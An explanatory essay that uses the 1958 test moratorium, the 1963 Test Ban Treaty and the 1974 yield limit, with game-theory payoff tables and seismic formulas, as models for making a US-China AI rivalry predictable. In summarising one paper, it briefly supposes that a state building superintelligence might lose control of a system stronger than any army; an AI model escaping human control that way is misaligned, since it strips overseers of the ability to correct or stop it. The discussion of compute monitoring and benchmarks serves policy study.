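# Nuclear Test Bans and the Outer Space Treaty as Models for Making AI Rivals Predictable

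## What predictability between rivals means and why it matters

From 1958 on, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some parts of their military rivalry while it continued. They stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time. In 1963 they signed a treaty that forbids nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, and in 1967 they joined other countries in the Outer Space Treaty, which sets basic rules for what states may do in space. Both treaties made it easier for each government to judge what the other was doing and would do next, although neither took any warheads out of service. Researchers who worry about a race between the United States and China to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now study these agreements as possible models.

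Predictability here means that each side can form accurate expectations of what a rival is doing and will do next, without having to trust it. A state that counts missile silos from a satellite, for example, does not need the other side's word. Predictability does not require disarmament either, since a state can predict a rival that keeps all its weapons. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States had spent billions on its space programme, and that the knowledge gained from space photography alone would be worth ten times the cost. PBS's *The beauty of earth from space* explains that he had military intelligence in mind.

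### Secrecy and worst-case planning

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows what happens without that knowledge. In 1957 the Soviet Union began a surge of missile tests and space launches, and US intelligence had to estimate how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil, would follow. Howard Stoertz of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reconstructed the episode in a 1968 study, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In December 1957 the estimators thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with new evidence, they estimated 10 to 25, and even that proved somewhat high.

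The error arose because US monitors could follow Soviet test launches but could see very little of the factories and launch sites. They knew the missile's range and general design fairly well, but not how many had been deployed. The estimators reasoned that missiles could be deployed without firm evidence of it, so they relied on what the Soviet Union was able to build and had reason to want. According to the 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The head of US Air Force intelligence still dissented and put the mid-1961 figure at about 50.

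Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that it took three or four weeks to find that the missile gap was "exactly the reverse" of what people had believed. The United States had roughly 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 300. McNamara credited the CIA with having seen this and said the Air Force had misread the data in good faith. But according to the CIA's own history, the official estimates that its director submitted also stayed far too high until mid-1961.

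Planners have a reason to overestimate a rival: an overestimate wastes money, while an underestimate could lead to their country's destruction. McNamara stated the rule in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967): "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He did not believe that the Soviet Union was seeking the power to destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would strengthen its forces as needed whatever Soviet leaders intended. Secrecy makes this rule expensive, because the less a state knows about its rival, the worse the worst plausible case becomes and the more weapons it builds. The rival then sees the new weapons and applies the same rule. McNamara called this an "action-reaction phenomenon", in a passage reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), and thought that it drove arms races regardless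 of either side's intentions.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, contrasts the war of 1914, which threats and insecurity may have brought on, with the 1930s, when Britain tried conciliation and war came anyway. A government that learns only from 1914 will reassure an aggressor, and one that learns only from the 1930s will frighten a rival that wanted peace. Knowing more about a rival's forces does not settle which kind of rival a government faces, but it does keep the government from basing its decision on weapons the rival doesn't have.

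### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

In the 1950s, most Americans who thought about disarmament and military strategy regarded them as opposites. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, proposed instead that a country could think seriously about its own military posture and also about "collaborating with our enemies to improve it". Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that the relation between potential enemies is never pure conflict, because both want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway.

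The argument concerned surprise attack. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that wants peace may still attack when it thinks war is near, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its preparations alarm the other side, which prepares in turn. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to feel safe from a first strike, and may even gain when its enemy's retaliatory weapons become harder to destroy.

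Arms control in this sense need not mean fewer weapons. As Michael Krepon recounts in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Schelling and Halperin allowed for more of some weapons and fewer of others, for unilateral steps, and for tacit understandings as well as treaties. The benefits they listed included fewer false alarms and the assurance that if one side showed restraint, the other would too.

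Jervis is broadly sympathetic to the theory but criticises it for treating the two sides as interchangeable. Some states may be more aggressive than others, and the greatest progress in arms control came when the Soviet system liberalised under Mikhail Gorbachev, which suggests that a country's internal politics can matter more than how well an agreement is designed. But the treaties of 1963 and 1967 came about two decades before Gorbachev took power, so useful agreements do not always require liberalisation.

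### A norm, a legal limit, verification and a confidence-building measure

Rivals, such as two hostile countries that both test long-range missiles, have several tools for making themselves predictable. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between them.

A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct. If two countries never fire test missiles over each other's cities, and both would treat such a flight as an outrage, they have a norm, even if no law or other document states it.

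A legal limit is a binding rule that forbids or caps an activity. For example, the two countries might sign a treaty that limits each to ten test launches a year. Each government then knows what the other has promised, but the treaty gives it no evidence of what the other does.

Verification supplies that evidence by gathering and judging information on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Each country could count launches with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. It could instead send inspectors, who would see more but might learn secrets that the host has good reason to protect. Countries must still judge the evidence, because an unexplained flash on a satellite image might be an eleventh launch or a factory fire.

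A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting capabilities, such as a notification or a hotline. For example, two countries might announce their launches a day ahead so that neither mistakes a test for an attack, while both remain free to launch as often as they like. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The security scholar Erica Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), because they don't restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement.

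### Two games

Which of these tools two rivals need depends on why they would race. Two small games illustrate this. In each, two states choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are scores for how much a state likes each outcome.

In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
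|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

A state will match its rival if it is sure what the rival will do. If the rival will restrain itself, restraint is worth 4 to the state and racing 3; if the rival will race, racing is worth 2 and restraint 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

Usually a state is unsure whether its rival will race or show restraint. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. At 50 percent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so two states that would both prefer mutual restraint end up racing out of fear. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing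 2.8.

Each state will restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and a notification or a well-kept norm may be enough to raise its expectations that far. The threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, a state would need to think its rival only a little more than 22 percent likely to restrain itself.

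In a prisoner's dilemma, each state likes racing alone best.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 4 | 1 |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about autonomous weapons. If two countries both keep to a strict limit, they stay at rough parity. If one secretly builds swarms of armed drones while the other keeps to the limit, the builder gains a decisive edge in the air, which it prefers to parity. If both build, they end up in an expensive and dangerous arms race.

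Expecting a rival to show restraint does not make restraint the better choice here. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoff is 3*p* for restraint and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, for racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 4 by cheating instead of 3.

The chance of getting caught can change this. Suppose the two states have agreed on restraint and the rival is keeping the agreement. If the other state cheats, the rival has probability *q* of detecting it early enough to start racing too. The cheater gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, as when both race. Cheating is therefore worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is greater than one-third. For example, cheating is worth 3.25 if the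 chance of getting caught is one in four, but 2.5 if it is one in two.

Early detection also protects a state that keeps its promise, because catching a cheater in time raises its payoff from 0 to 1. The state's best choice then depends again on what it expects its rival to do. If each side has an even chance of catching the other in time, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint.

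The rival has to discover the cheating before the cheater secures its lead. If it does so later, the cheater keeps its 4, however certain the discovery is. The computer scientist Mark Daley makes the same point about AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that a system that finds a forbidden AI model only after its makers have finished and copied it "provides information, not a warning".

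### The rivalry over AI

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust gradually as they process data. A training run is the computing process that produces a model or substantially improves one. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

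Compute matters to arms control because a large training run is hard to hide completely. It takes thousands of advanced chips in one or more data centres and a great deal of electricity and cooling, and it leaves traces before the model is finished. Daley considers monitoring compute defensible for now, though only as a warning sign. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute, and a model can gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, without a new training run.

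As in the Cold War, two nuclear-armed powers regard a technology as decisive, and each knows only part of what the other is doing with it. Lonergan quotes President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan. She also finds that the two countries share fears, above all about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pattern of the missile gap could also repeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea that there is a race takes hold.

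Researchers disagree about which game the two countries are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) concludes that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that, if so, a rival might attack data centres to prevent it, the builder might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever commanded the system could overturn the builder's own constitution. A state that understood these risks would race only if it expected others to. *GT-HarmBench*, by contrast, classes races for AI capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas.

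In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether states race depends on what their governments believe. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. If governments consider losing control of AI bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, the states can face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. When governments fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, and this is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited today but growing as concern about AI rises.

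No government can observe how its rival ranks these outcomes, so it cannot be sure which game the two are playing. A hotline or a statement of principles helps only if that game is the trust dilemma, whereas timely detection helps in both.

Some rivals may want warning even if they will not accept limits. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a set amount of compute and let each other monitor them, while both go on developing AI. The agreement makes sense if neither country expects a small lead to last and a surprise would harm either one. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has much less reason to agree, because warning would help its rival catch up.

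## The testing moratorium of 1958 and the Test Ban Treaty of 1963

From late 1958 until it collapsed in August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium on nuclear tests. No treaty bound them, so each government could end its halt at will, and they had no agreed way of checking on one another. In 1963 the three signed the Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The banned tests are largely those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

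### Fallout and the pressure to stop

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The test, called Bravo, had a yield of 15,000 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15 million tons of TNT and nearly twice what the testers had expected. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the blast spread dangerous levels of fallout, or radioactive debris, over some 5,000 square miles. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere, and a movement against testing grew around the world.

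The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing continued. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that cigarettes would shorten lives far more. In 2001 two US health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

President Dwight Eisenhower was also worried about his country's reputation. In 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a long series of tests and, nine days later, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*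 (a comprehensive test ban treaty), note that this was awkward for Washington, which was weeks away from its own test series. Eisenhower called the announcement a "gimmick", but he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to send scientists to Geneva to study how to monitor a ban.

### What the Geneva experts could and could not detect

The Conference of Experts met in July and August 1958. The Soviet government regarded it as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists. The US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible and sent scientists with three junior diplomats as observers.

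The experts soon agreed that tests in the air and the sea could be detected from a distance. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a burst of radio waves, and its debris drifts to where aircraft can collect it. Underwater microphones can pick up the sound of an ocean explosion from far away. These signals cross borders, so a state can detect them with its own remote sensors, known as national technical means. Both sides had already done so. Soviet delegates later reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum that opened in Geneva in 1962, that President Harry Truman had announced the first Soviet test in 1949 before Moscow did. In 1958 the Soviet news agency had published the times and places of a long list of US tests.

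Tests in space were harder to detect, as a Pentagon panel still noted in 1962, but methods were improving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) describes one that used the upper atmosphere, which reflects long radio waves. A nuclear explosion at high altitude disturbs that layer and shifts a distant radio signal within about 100 millionths of a second. A solar flare has a similar effect but takes minutes.

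Underground tests were the main difficulty. If an explosion is deep enough, the rock traps the debris and only seismic waves escape. These are vibrations that earthquakes also produce. In 1958 the experts had data from just one such explosion, a US test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of comparable size.

To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. A clear downward movement therefore meant an earthquake, but when the event was small, background vibration often hid the first movement. Seismologists could rule out many events as tests, but they could not prove that an event was one. US officials saw no prospect of identifying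 an explosion "by seismic means alone", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. Proof would require a visit to the site, where inspectors might find radioactive debris.

The more monitoring stations there were, the fewer earthquakes would remain suspected nuclear tests. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two US physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. The conference settled on a British compromise of about 170, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Events that remained unidentified would need on-site inspection. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and US experts about 100. The conference did not settle who would decide whether to inspect. Western governments wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the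 Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### The moratorium and its collapse

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when treaty negotiations would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three powers hurried through a last series of tests before stopping.

During the moratorium, Soviet leaders could see that the open societies of the West were not testing, but the West could not confirm the same about the Soviet Union, as a Western delegate later told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. In April 1961, more than two years into the moratorium, the CIA director told President John F. Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether US intelligence detected a small Soviet test.

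New evidence about detection soon complicated the negotiations. In January 1959 the US delegation announced that new underground tests in Nevada had shown that the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five as the experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the correct number for those two countries was about zero.

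Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several errors, all in the same direction. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide each year, when there are about 7,500. He also underestimated how strongly an explosion shakes the ground, so he matched each explosion with weaker, more common earthquakes. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that the error took several years to find. American secrecy helped this overestimate survive, as Soviet secrecy had with the missile gap.

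A second dispute concerned decoupling, the idea that a state could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a very large cavity. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, calculated that this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that, with a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

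Other scientists accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could use it on that scale. One US panel thought a factor of ten was more likely, and another estimated that hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. Small experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory, though with a factor below 300. According to Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented the theory in Geneva with Latter, the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Daley observes that opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and what would happen if it failed. Both sides had technical arguments, and no one had yet tried the method with a nuclear weapon. Richards and Zavales conclude that it has turned out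 to be much more limited than people imagined in 1963.

Despite these quarrels, the two sides came close to an agreement in early 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, which US experts estimated to be about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that a moratorium also stop the smaller tests. The leaders planned to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a US U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit failed. In July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted 20.

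On 31 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded its first weapon the next day. US acoustic sensors registered the blast almost at once. The Soviet government cited the crisis over Berlin and recent French tests, but it had plainly been preparing for some time. A panel under Bethe found that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary work for their test series during the moratorium. The US laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. The first US test, two weeks after the Soviet one, yielded 2.6 kilotons. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of at least 50,000 kilotons, the largest ever. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including some in space, such as the US test Starfish Prime.

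The moratorium had stopped nuclear explosions but not preparations for new tests. The US government would have needed to know about those preparations to predict the end of the pause, and it had only one day's notice. Many Americans felt cheated, although Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. The episode led the US military to insist that the country stay ready to test under any future ban.

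### Three inspections or seven

Between 1960 and 1963 the dispute over inspections narrowed to a difference of a few a year. A new US research programme lowered the estimated number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union from 100 a year to about 40. Earlier estimates had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to a range of 12 to 20, then to 8 to 10, and then to seven. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three in November 1961, insisting that national technical means were enough. In December 1962 it again offered two or three.

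Khrushchev believed that this last step would settle the matter. He wrote to Kennedy that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat in October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean denied it and the US interpreter supported him, but no US record of the conversation exists. Khrushchev thought he had met the American terms, only for the Americans to raise them. The Americans thought they had cut their demand by more than half, while the Soviet Union had merely returned to its 1960 offer.

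The US delegation also described the kind of inspection it wanted in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963). The United States and Britain would choose which events to inspect in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union would choose which to inspect in theirs. A team of 20 to 28 people, including 14 technical experts from the other side, could search an area of up to 500 square kilometres on foot and from low-flying aircraft, and could drill. The host could send observers and keep the team out of sensitive defence sites. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained that Moscow wanted to agree on a number without saying "the number of what". The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to settle the number first and regarded the discussion of details as a way to avoid doing so.

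In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the US representative William Foster gave one objection to a quota of three inspection visits a year. He said the inspecting side would have to save one visit until almost the end of the year, leaving two for the rest of it, because the other side could test freely once the quota was used up.

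Khrushchev saw every inspection as a chance to spy, and he told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add a single one. He had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The United States had many more strategic warheads at the time, and the weaker side may prefer to keep its rival uncertain about its strength.

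The Federation of American Scientists reported figures from congressional hearings that can be used to estimate how useful the visits were. About 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. Distant stations could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and provided some evidence that another 75 were. The remaining 75 were unidentified.

Suppose 75 events in a year go unidentified, of which four are hidden tests and the rest are earthquakes. Suppose also that inspectors choose events at random and that a visit to the site of a test always produces proof. With three visits, the chance that all of them go to earthquakes is 71/75 × 70/74 × 69/73, or about 85 percent, so the inspectors have a 15 percent chance of catching at least one test. With seven visits the chance rises to 33 percent, and with the 20 Washington first wanted it is 72 percent. A state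 that carries out only one hidden test has a 4 percent chance of being caught with three visits and a 9 percent chance with seven.

Inspectors would not have chosen at random, however. They could have ruled out events under deep water and used intelligence to look for signs of drilling or mining. If this reduced the list from 75 events to 30, with the four tests still on it, the chances would more than double.

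| Unidentified events, including four tests | Three visits | Seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15% | 33% |
| 30 | 36% | 68% |

Three visits with the shorter list are slightly better than seven with the longer one, so better information about where to look was worth as much as the four visits the two governments disagreed about. The automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that Khrushchev had offered to allow on Soviet soil would have supplied some of this information. But he offered only three, and Washington wanted seven. All these percentages are too high, since a real team might search the right area and find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the US delegation, thought in 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

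### Who decides what is adequate

No calculation of this kind shows whether 33 percent is enough. In her history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that monitoring technology alone does not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Instruments and experiments show roughly how much risk remains, and political actors decide how much to tolerate. They may also exploit real uncertainty, as when someone who opposes any treaty demands a level of certainty that no system can provide.

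The record of the test-ban talks supports much of this. When a Soviet diplomat asked for the exact relation between seismic data and the number of inspections, Foster doubted that there was one and said political judgments were involved. Kennedy had privately authorised him to settle for five inspections. US officials also applied different standards. In 1959 Eisenhower wanted only a "reasonable level of deterrence", meaning enough risk of discovery to deter a government from cheating. Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the talks, demanded a "reasonably foolproof" system in 1963 and called anything less a danger to national survival.

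Rusk gave senators a fuller definition in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Verification had to deter violations, any undetected violation had to be too small to change the military balance, and the United States had to be ready in case the Soviet Union left the treaty. By that definition, the acceptable chance of missing a test depends on how much a state could gain from the test. Dodd believed that a few secret tests might produce a decisive new weapon, but Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara did not, so they could have disagreed about the treaty even if they had agreed on every seismic measurement.

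Detection limits were real, whatever risk Washington or Moscow was willing to tolerate. In 1963 a one-kiloton explosion in soft ground might have gone unnoticed. The number of inspections the United States requested also partly followed the data. The original 20 amounted to one-fifth of the roughly 100 suspicious events that officials expected each year. When the estimated number of earthquakes fell to 40, one-fifth came to eight, close to the seven that Washington finally requested. The data explain why the number fell, but not why one-fifth was the right share. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, later made the same distinction. It treated the size of explosion that seismologists can monitor with confidence as a technical question, and whether a treaty is verifiable as part of a political debate.

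The technical judgments of 1963 were too pessimistic. Seismologists were just discovering that explosions produce much weaker surface waves, which travel along the ground, than earthquakes whose deep waves are equally strong. The difference is more than sixfold on average, and it proved a far better way to tell the two apart than the first movement of the ground. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. But better science might not have saved the comprehensive ban, since they doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

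### The treaty and its results

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more willing to compromise. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and Kennedy called for an end to Cold War hostility and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests and so did not need inspections. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days.

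The treaty has five short articles. It bans tests in the air, under water and in space, as well as any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that carries it out. A party can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The text has no provisions for verification, because the parties assumed their own national technical means would be enough.

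Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore the support of the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, thought these promises came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

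The counts given by Burr and Montford and by Richards and Zavales show how completely testing moved underground.

| Tests | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 231 between 1953 and 1958 alone | None |
| In the atmosphere, by France and China | France began in 1960 | 50 by France in the South Pacific, 23 by China |
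| Underground, by all countries | One fully contained test before the 1958 conference | More than 1,500 in three decades, about one a week |

Fallout decreased greatly, but Richards and Zavales find that the treaty had little effect on the development of nuclear weapons. It did more for predictability, since Washington and Moscow could each expect the other to test only underground and could verify this themselves. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear violation of any test-ban treaty. Each side still found it much harder to judge what the other was testing underground.

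More than 100 countries signed, but France and China refused. Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. President Charles de Gaulle replied that France could not accept help with conditions on how it used its weapons, because that would be "incompatible with sovereignty". China, which had not yet tested a weapon, saw the treaty as a US and Soviet attempt to keep it from getting one. This was partly true. US officials hoped the treaty would at least isolate China, and Kennedy had told his negotiator to ask about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev avoided the subject. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980.

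## The 150-kiloton limit and the joint measurements of 1988

The treaty of 1963 set no limit on the size of underground tests. On 3 July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismic stations around the world easily detected explosions of this size, so the dispute was about their yield.

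### A limit without its data

In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, deputy head of the US delegation, recalls flying to Moscow for "a few days" of technical talks. The talks lasted five weeks and produced a treaty that was complete except for the yield limit, which the negotiators left blank.

Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet foreign ministry, repeats a story from a former aide to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). In this version, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that Nixon first proposed 100, and Kissinger raised the figure because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at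 least 150. They add that seismologists could readily have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150, so the choice probably had more to do with the US weapons programme than with verification.

The limit banned tests of a size that both countries had been carrying out. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States at least 13. But the two governments had delayed the limit until 1976, so both could test their next large warheads first. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told Congress that the United States had used the delay to get the data it needed for the warheads of its MX and Trident II missiles.

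The negotiators knew that yields would be hard to measure from abroad. In a protocol to the treaty, each side promised to describe the boundaries and geology of its test sites and to give the yield, time, depth and location of two tests in each geologically distinct area. The other side could compare these yields with its own seismic records. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.

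The two sides were to exchange the data when they ratified the treaty, but ratification stalled. President Jimmy Carter wanted a ban on all tests and feared that opponents in the Senate would use the smaller treaty to block it. President Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and said that the 1974 treaty needed better verification. Ifft notes that the treaty had few friends in the United States, because supporters of testing feared it would lead to a full ban and supporters of a full ban thought it was a diversion. Both countries therefore observed the limit without the data they had agreed were essential to verify it, and doubts about verification then became a reason not to ratify.

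### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the yield of a distant explosion, seismologists first work out its magnitude. They usually use P waves, the compression waves that arrive first. At each station they take the largest swing of the ground, *A*, in nanometres, divide it by the duration of one cycle, *T*, in seconds, and add a correction for distance, *C*:

magnitude = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

They then average the results from many stations. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means ten times as much ground motion. A second formula relates magnitude to yield in kilotons:

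magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The constants come from earlier explosions of known yield. The first, *a*, is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is the amount by which magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Solving for the yield gives:

yield = 10^((magnitude − *a*)/*b*)

The constants depend on the place. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give 4.45 and 0.75. For well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada they give 3.92 and 0.81. Suppose that stations record an explosion of magnitude 6.1:

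- With the Semipalatinsk constants, (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, and 10^2.2 is about 158 kilotons.
- With the Nevada constants, (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, and 10^2.69 is about 490 kilotons.

The same reading therefore means a test close to the limit in Kazakhstan or one more than three times the limit in Nevada.

The main reason is that the upper mantle under Nevada is hot, so it absorbs more of an explosion's P waves than the rock under Semipalatinsk does. By these formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, so the Semipalatinsk explosion moves distant ground about two and a half times as much. The rock around the device also matters, because solid granite and softer sedimentary rock turn different shares of the energy into seismic waves.

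US officials had evidence of the problem by 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

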